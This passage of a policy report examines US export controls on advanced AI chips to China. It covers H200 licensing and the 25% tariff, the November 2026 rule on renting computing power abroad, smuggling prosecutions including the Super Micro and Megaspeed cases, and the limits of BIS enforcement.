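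Supporters of tighter controls often accept the point about competitors but conclude instead that the allies should restrict their companies too. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that further restrictions would push China to develop its own machines. But BIS noted in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had already sought an independent chip industry for decades. Restrictions can still strengthen that effort by giving Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML or Applied Materials. Whether this outweighs the delay the restrictions cause depends on how long Chinese machines take to become good enough, which varies greatly by type of tool.

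Allied governments also object to American law deciding what their companies may sell, particularly as China can retaliate against them. The December 2024 exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands partly addressed this by leaving exports from those countries under their own governments' control. South Korea did not get an exemption. Its chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix need American equipment to run their large memory factories in China. The US government withdrew the two companies' standing authorisations in September 2025, then gave them annual licences for 2026. These kept the factories supplied but left the companies dependent on a new American decision each year.

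## What can Chinese companies lawfully buy or rent?

A company in China can buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government grants a licence, but it has almost no chance of a licence for the faster B200. It can also rent either chip in a data centre abroad. Until November 2026, renting appeared to need no US licence. The supplier of a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than 757 H100s.

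| What the Chinese company wants | What US rules require |
|---|---|
| H200s for a data centre in China | A licence, which BIS considers case by case if the seller meets certain conditions |
| B200s for a data centre in China | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Either chip for its own data centre in another country | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Up to 12 million TPP of rented computing power abroad | No licence for the rental, unless the company uses more than half of the data centre |
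| More than 12 million TPP of rented computing power abroad | A licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Rented computing power in the United States | Outside the November 2026 rule |

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in its quarter to April 2025 before the new licence requirement stopped sales. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply contracts it no longer expected to use.

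In July, while the two governments were negotiating a trade truce, Nvidia announced that US officials had promised to license the H20 after all. The approvals came in August with an unusual demand. President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from the sales. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

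In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in China, and that the government would take 25%. BIS turned the announcement into a licensing policy on 15 January 2026 and said the conditions would keep China's advanced computing from exceeding what the United States had or could supply.

### Conditions on an H200 sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security considers an application case by case only if the seller certifies that it meets these conditions:

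- The seller's exports of the product to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports will not delay any American order for advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers. The seller must give BIS a description of the buyer's screening and physical security, and a list of the remote users it expects in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
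- The chips will not go to military or intelligence users, or to work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Military and intelligence users may not have remote access to them either.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller has declared.

The volume cap counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, or 660 times the amount that Chinese companies can rent from a foreign data centre without a licence. The cap therefore keeps China behind the United States in H200s but still allows very large sales.

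A Chinese cloud company can buy H200s and rent them to others, but it needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights (the numbers that training produces) to anyone not named in the license application.

These conditions depend heavily on the buyer's honesty. An American laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but it can't tell who will use the chip in Shanghai a year later. Inspectors in the 1990s had the same difficulty with exported computers.

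BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 extra licence applications a year.

### The payment to the US government

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to send chips bound for China through the United States. The testing condition requires it to, and the US government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) raises several doubts about whether the tariff is lawful. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. But he exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and many other domestic uses, so the tariff may apply only to chips bound for other countries. A court could decide that he was charging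 for export licences rather than adjusting imports. Defenders of the tariff can answer that it encourages companies to make chips in the United States, where they would be exempt. The Supreme Court also upheld import fees under the same section in 1976.

The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. The government can argue that a tariff under a different law is not such a fee, but this is harder to believe because Trump signed the tariff one day before the licensing policy took effect. No court appears to have ruled on what the phrase covers.

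The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on export shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes because they burdened exporting. It upheld a general income tax on a company that mainly exported, because every company paid the same tax. If the 25% tariff applies only to exported chips, it looks more like the taxes the Court struck down. The government could call it a charge for testing and licensing, but such a charge should roughly match the cost of the service, and this one rises with the value of the chips.

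A court may never settle these questions. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because BIS could refuse their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to company records. Congress could settle them by changing the law. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licences for certain chips unless Congress approved them.

### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing allowed

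The H20 policy change brought Nvidia very little business. The company reported no H20 sales to customers in China in its quarter to July 2025, and about $50 million of H20 sales in the next quarter. It attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

The Chinese government had discouraged the purchases. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door" that outsiders could use to track or disable it. Nvidia said it did not. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

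Chinese authorities resisted the H200 too. In January 2026, Reuters reported that they had told customs agents not to let the chip in. Later that month, it reported that they had approved some purchases by large internet companies, with conditions. In late February, six weeks into the new American policy, Nvidia told investors that the US government had licensed small quantities. Nvidia had not earned anything from them yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

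Beijing has a difficult choice because Chinese AI developers want faster chips now, but each H200 they buy takes a sale from Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. Washington could also cut off the supply again, as it did with the H20. During at least the first months of the H200 policy, Chinese restrictions seem to have limited sales as much as American ones did.

### Chinese companies in other countries

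The January 2026 policy covers only chips for use in China and Macau. If a large Chinese internet company wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS applies a presumption of denial. BIS does not explain in the January rule why a Chinese company should find it easier to get the chips in China than abroad.

The restriction on Chinese companies abroad dates from October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes it as a way to stop companies from getting restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. A seller needs a licence if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The rule applies wherever the chips are going and whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List.

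In 2025 it became less clear how much of this still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote many of the chip controls in January, but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes lasting confusion about which parts of the rule remained valid, including parts that only confirmed earlier BIS guidance. BIS later clarified that certain older chip controls were still in effect, according to National Law Review.

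A more serious dispute is over what "for" means in the 2023 rule, which requires a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. Many companies took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would own or receive. In November 2026 BIS said that the phrase had always covered more than that. On its reading, a data centre in Japan obtains chips "for" a Chinese company if that company pays for them indirectly or rents more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves.

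### Why renting appeared to be legal

A company that rents computing power never receives the chips. BIS had advised that "providing computational capacity" was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance, which the cloud industry widely relied on. The policy was nearly twenty years old by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

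According to Ryan Fedasiuk, a specialist in US–China technology policy, the Commerce Department considered controlling computing services in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it lacked the authority (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

Renting became much more important once Chinese companies could not buy the best chips. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. These servers use Blackwell chips, which Moonshot had almost no chance of buying for use in China.

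Renting leaves the United States with some control, because the data centre can cut off a customer and BIS can refuse the data centre more chips. But a customer that has finished training a model can download the weights and keep them, so cutting off its access only slows work on its next model.

BIS tried to discourage some of this in a May 2025 policy statement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. BIS said that supplying chips to a data centre to train AI models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also said that a foreign company whose training work could support such uses might be added to the Entity List. But the statement did not limit ordinary commercial rental.

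### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, to control computing power by limiting where chips could go. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. It would have capped most other countries at about 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

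The rule had allowances for small orders and trusted operators. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without it counting toward its country's cap. Large cloud companies could have applied for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that they would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models, so a data centre that trained such a model for a Chinese customer could have needed a licence to hand it over.

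Chip companies and several partner governments objected because the caps would have restricted countries such as India and Switzerland as well as customers working for China. BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply and had no replacement for the next eighteen months.

Members of Congress proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to the use of controlled chips over a network. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

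### The limit of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other Country Group D:5 countries. The limit is enough for at most 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or three full 72-chip racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 servers.

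TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much computing power customers can use at one time, not how much they use over a year. A customer can still do a lot within the limit by running the chips for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 chip time. With 757 H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H800s, a customer could repeat that training in about five months, plus time for the experiments that come first. Developers of the largest models in 2026 use far more computing power than that, so the limit affects them much more.

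The 12 million limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. It also covers "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. The examples below assume the chips are in a country where they don't need a licence for another reason.

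| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | TPP rented | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 5,000 at each of two linked sites | 400 at each | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 800 | 500, all to one company | 7.9 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |

A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. That would work well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. Training one large model across several sites is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Connecting the sites for that purpose might make them count as linked data centres.

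### Checking the customer's customers

Chip sellers used to concentrate on the company receiving their hardware, but the November rule also requires them to find out whom that company serves. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about the restricted use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

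The checks can also extend to customers with no Chinese owners. If a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing, BIS counts that as computing power "for" the Chinese company. Holland & Knight reports that the same applies when the data centre's customer provides AI models to a Chinese company, a description that could fit many ordinary software suppliers.

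BIS treats a change from a permitted to a restricted use as a new transfer of the chips, even if they never move. A data centre operator that lawfully bought chips for European customers may therefore need a licence before it rents a large share of them to a Chinese customer. If the operator bought the chips without a licence after the rule took effect, the seller must warn it that such a rental may require one.

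Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must receive a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Applying by then is not enough. The deadline is tight, given that chip licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Operators' contracts may also not entitle them to the information they now need from customers.

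BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, videos or other content to show to a user. A Chinese-owned shopping site can rent any number of chips abroad to rank its goods, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. It can't use the same chips to run a chatbot or write product descriptions, because the exception excludes anything that generates new content. A data centre operator may find it hard to check how the chips are being used, since the same servers can do both jobs.

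### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS reviews these applications case by case, taking into account how well the country enforces its own export controls. Fedasiuk says the four Asian countries have been hubs for sending chips on to China or renting them to Chinese AI developers. He finds Brazil a less obvious choice, but notes that it has a lot of computing power and weaker rules on disclosing who owns a business.

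Companies with American headquarters or parents can receive chips in these five countries without a licence, if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on what it delivered and to whom. This gives Microsoft or Amazon an advantage over a Malaysian competitor that wants to build the same data centre. But the limit on Chinese customers still applies to American operators abroad.

BIS can add more countries to the list. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

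### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act gives the government power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology, but does not mention renting out computers. Critics of BIS can point out that the agency said in its guidance for years that such rentals were not subject to the regulations, and that it asked Congress for the power it now claims to have.

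BIS has a reasonable answer for new chips. It has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. Requiring a licence for chips that will serve Chinese customers is a similar restriction, and the licence still applies to a shipment of hardware. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls".

A data centre that changes its customers is a harder case for BIS, but the regulations offer some support because they define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. BIS's position is weakest for data centres that keep serving the same Chinese customers, because neither the location nor the use of their chips has changed. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these operators would break by continuing without a licence.

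The claim about the 2023 rule is also open to challenge. BIS's May 2025 guidance on this kind of business did not say that companies had needed a licence since 2023 to supply data centres used mainly by Chinese customers, which is odd if the requirement already existed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past projects "contestable". A company that follows the advice to report itself would be admitting to a violation that a court might not recognise.

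Anyone challenging the rule would have limited options. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law under which companies usually ask courts to overturn federal rules. A company could still sue on the grounds that BIS had exceeded its powers, or make that argument in its defence if BIS tried to penalise it. But suppliers that depend on BIS for licences may prefer to submit comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. The rule remains in force in the meantime.

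The rule's origin may add to the doubts. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says this is the first BIS rule he has seen that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS may be less willing to defend or enforce it.

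### Enforcement and lost business

Fedasiuk supports the rule but says its effect will depend on enforcement. Rented chips are in one respect easier to control than smuggled ones, because a data centre must track how many chips each customer uses to bill them, and its records can show that use long after the chips arrived. The customer's identity is harder to establish. A Chinese company can rent through a firm in another country whose owners have no visible link to it, and an operator that earns money from the contract has little incentive to check closely.

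BIS also has little direct power over a data centre in Thailand whose owner has no business in the United States. The agency's main threat is to cut off future chips, spare parts and software. That should deter an operator that hopes to expand, but not one that expects to serve a single Chinese customer for a few years and then close.

Opponents of the rule argue that it will cost American companies sales. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, an earlier analysis of the bills before Congress, warned that limits on remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States too. Nvidia sells fewer chips if its customers can't serve the Chinese market, and cloud companies may lose international clients that don't want to disclose their owners or business partners.

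A data centre that turns away a Chinese customer may lose little while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, because it can often rent the same chips to someone else. Operators that built a site for one large Chinese client and relied on that contract to borrow money will lose more.

The rule could also send some computing work back to China, because a Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia has more reason to seek H200s for a data centre at home. If BIS refuses many rental licences but approves large H200 sales, it will move computing power from places where an operator can cut off the customer to a country where American officials have much less influence.

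## How do chips reach China without a licence?

In the typical smuggling case brought by American prosecutors, the chips left the United States with papers that looked lawful. A company ordered Nvidia servers, told the seller they would stay in a country such as Malaysia, and then sent them on to China. By mid-November 2026 the government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's article in The Legal 500. The largest case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. Estimates of how many chips reached China illegally in 2024 range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

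### How a typical scheme works

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to distributors, cloud companies and other buyers. A smuggler therefore rarely has to deal with Nvidia and mainly needs a company that a server maker or distributor will accept as a customer.

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling chips through Hao Global, a company he had founded in 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It had almost no money of its own. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that companies and people tied to China paid for the chips with more than $50 million in transfers. In a Tampa case, one of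 five compared in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal.

The buyer then gives the seller a false account of who will use the chips. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the products had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. Other buyers name a customer in a country where the chips need no licence, as was the case in Malaysia and Singapore until November 2026. A seller can confirm that the customer exists but can't easily find out what the customer will do with the servers.

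The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes a purchase order, cited in a California indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, an accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

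Smugglers may also disguise the goods. Hsu's shipping papers described advanced chips as "computer servers". His first shipment went to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong. In a related case, prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers in New Jersey to replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. An undercover agent watched them do it in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

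Apart from the relabelling, little of this would have surprised the investigators who traced Werner Bruchhausen's front companies in the 1970s.

### The main prosecutions

| Case | Value or quantity | Chips | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | $160.8 million bought or ordered | H100, H200 | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, New York | About $2.5 billion bought | H100, H200, B200 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is a fugitive |
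| Lui, California | More than $300 million | A100, H100 | Charged in autumn 2026 |
| Nine people, Taiwan | 74 servers | B300 | Charged in August 2026 |

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to court documents cited in Townhall's *Houston Firm Owner Pleads Guilty as U.S. Seizes $50M in Illicit Nvidia* (2025). The US attorney in Houston called it the first conviction for diverting AI technology. The $160.8 million total includes chips that never left the United States. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, and agents stopped other shipments, including 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

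In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the California server maker Super Micro and sat on its board. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor who allegedly acted as broker and "fixer". The indictment accuses them of supplying China with servers through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, which is the most this route could have diverted. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

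The alleged cover-up relied on fake servers. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China and the inspectors saw shells that didn't work. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

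Sun has since pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who is due in court in May 2027, or of Chang. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says the servers went through a Thai company to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

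Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. He faces charges of smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money, over the 27 servers and many others. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official claimed that Lui had sold the equipment to the Chinese government, but no court has tested the claim.

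Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip than the B200, had entered China. Supermicro told customers in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that the authorities had confirmed it was not a target of the investigation.

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes alone. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud by false representation over servers from Dell and Super Micro. In the *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025), the home affairs minister promises to act against such false statements. The American rule can still lead to prosecutions in Singapore, because it gives buyers a reason to lie about where the servers are going.

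### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025. That figure comes from Bloomberg, cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American and Singaporean officials have investigated whether some of the chips went on to China. By early December 2026 neither government had announced charges against the company.

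Megaspeed began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to a company named after Huang Le, a businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. By November 2023, an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman, held the shares. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

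The sequence below comes from official accounts. The Straits Times reported the American dates in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) and the Singaporean dates in *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

- 2024: The Commerce Department opens an investigation after spotting suspicious activity.
- February 2025: Singapore's police and customs begin their own investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.
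- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June American officials check the site in Singapore and interview Alice Huang, then chief executive. The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation.
- February 2026: Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed offences over the suspected false declarations.
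- 23 November 2026: BIS puts Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List.

Singapore's police wanted to know whether servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia were later sent elsewhere. They needed records from other countries, and the Home Affairs Ministry says the United States gave them limited help in getting information from Super Micro. The police warned Alice Huang for playing down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

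Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and has cooperated with American inspections. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. It has since hired outside lawyers to investigate.

No official has publicly shown that Megaspeed sent any chips to China. Evidence that it served Chinese customers would not prove that it did, because until November 2026 a company in Singapore could apparently rent chips in Malaysia to such customers without a US licence. One of the companies that BIS listed with Megaspeed is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian business. The arrangement could have paid for rented computing power or for hardware. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, even renting might have been a violation if it took up more than half of a data centre.

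Nvidia's board is investigating whether its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared confidential information with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with her, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The attorney general said the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy, and China rejects the allegation.

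Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, but that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales after some attempts to inspect shipments failed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The day before, the general counsel had given two House committees an account that lawmakers said contradicted Huang's (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

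Senators also asked about a November 2025 interview in which Huang said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then, Nvidia had been refusing to supply Megaspeed for five months. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang answered that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he had learned of the "no sell" decision only after June 2025, and couldn't remember when. His assurance of "no diversion" is weak because an inspection was blocked and Nvidia had not been able to look everywhere, although a blocked inspection doesn't prove smuggling.

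BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Until the listing, American law did not require other suppliers to treat Megaspeed differently from any other Singaporean cloud company. BIS had added no organisations to the list since October 2025, and had delayed adding more than 100 others while the Trump administration tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting in *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Business Times).

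The listing may also cover fewer chips than it appears to. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that BIS left out a designation known as Footnote 4, which extends a listing to many foreign-made chips. He argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the most advanced chips are subject to US rules wherever they are made. For those chips, the listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. McGuire's objection is stronger for foreign-made chips below the performance limits, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy.

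### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips at the border, so researchers look for evidence of them in court papers, resellers' advertisements, Chinese purchasing documents and press interviews with traders. They can also compare a country's chip imports with what its data centres could plausibly use. Nvidia's published sales figures are little help because they long recorded the country Nvidia billed, which could differ from the country the chips went to. Nvidia stopped publishing its Singapore figure shortly after it cut off Megaspeed.

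The best-known estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on press reports and other public signs of trade in restricted chips. Such evidence can lead to an overcount, since two articles may describe the same shipment and traders may advertise chips they don't have, or to an undercount, since careful smugglers may leave no public trace.

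Later court papers allow a rough comparison. If each of the 27 servers in the Lui purchase order held the usual eight H100s, the price was about $35,000 a chip. At that price, 140,000 chips would have cost about $4.9 billion. The Super Micro and Lui cases, plus the chips that Hsu got through, come to about $2.85 billion, or roughly 81,000 chips. That assumes prosecutors prove every allegation and that everything the Southeast Asian company bought went to China. The purchases also spanned at least two years.

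If the main allegations in the court cases are true, the bottom of the range therefore looks too low, but the cases don't confirm the central estimate. Prosecutors catch only some smugglers, and one unresolved case could change the total substantially. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware would be about 131,000 chips at the same price. Nobody has established how many of them, if any, reached China.

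Far more chips reached China through lawful sales than through smuggling. In mid-2024 SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. But an H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, so 140,000 smuggled H100s would have supplied about 2.2 billion TPP, compared with 2.4 billion from a million H20s. Smuggling 10,000 H100s would have added only 7% to the H20 total. Some of the smuggled chips were older A100s, which lowers both figures, and TPP understates how useful the H20 is for running models. Still, at the central estimate, smuggling gave Chinese companies about as much capacity for training large models as Nvidia's lawful sales did that year.

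These figures leave out the dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, which also reached China unlawfully but as parts of Chinese processors.

### What BIS can check

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2024 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of what the company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent on servers, and it covers licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use product.

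The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officials made 1,786 of these checks after delivery and only 54 before shipment. Export control officers at American embassies did 88% of the checks. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes the transit countries in most of the chip cases. BIS says it is greatly increasing its enforcement staff in 2026.

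Visits also have limited value if inspectors read only labels. The fake servers in the Super Micro case allegedly had the right serial numbers, but they would not have run a program. Inspectors could pick machines at random and test them. If a tenth of 2,107 servers were fake, testing 30 would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Testing would take longer than counting boxes and need staff who know the equipment, and it would show only that the servers were there on the day of the visit.

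BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. But one company, Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Its case concerned design software, and the 2026 penalty on Applied Materials concerned chipmaking tools, so neither is much evidence of how well BIS catches chip smugglers.

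Large fines work best against companies that have assets or a business to lose. Hao Global had almost no assets, and a trader who stays beyond the reach of US authorities, as Chang has, may never face an American court. BIS may achieve more by pressing server makers to check their customers, because a company like Super Micro has a business to protect. That pressure is weaker when the seller can plausibly say it didn't know where the servers were going.

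The new rules will add to BIS's workload, because it now has to review applications for Malaysia, Singapore and the other newly covered countries. In 2025 it handled about 30,500 licence applications, which took an average of 62 days each, though a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. A licence requirement makes a false statement easier to punish and gives officials a chance to question the buyer before the chips leave. But a front company can lie to BIS just as it can to a server maker, and 54 pre-shipment checks in a year is very few.

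### Chips that report their location

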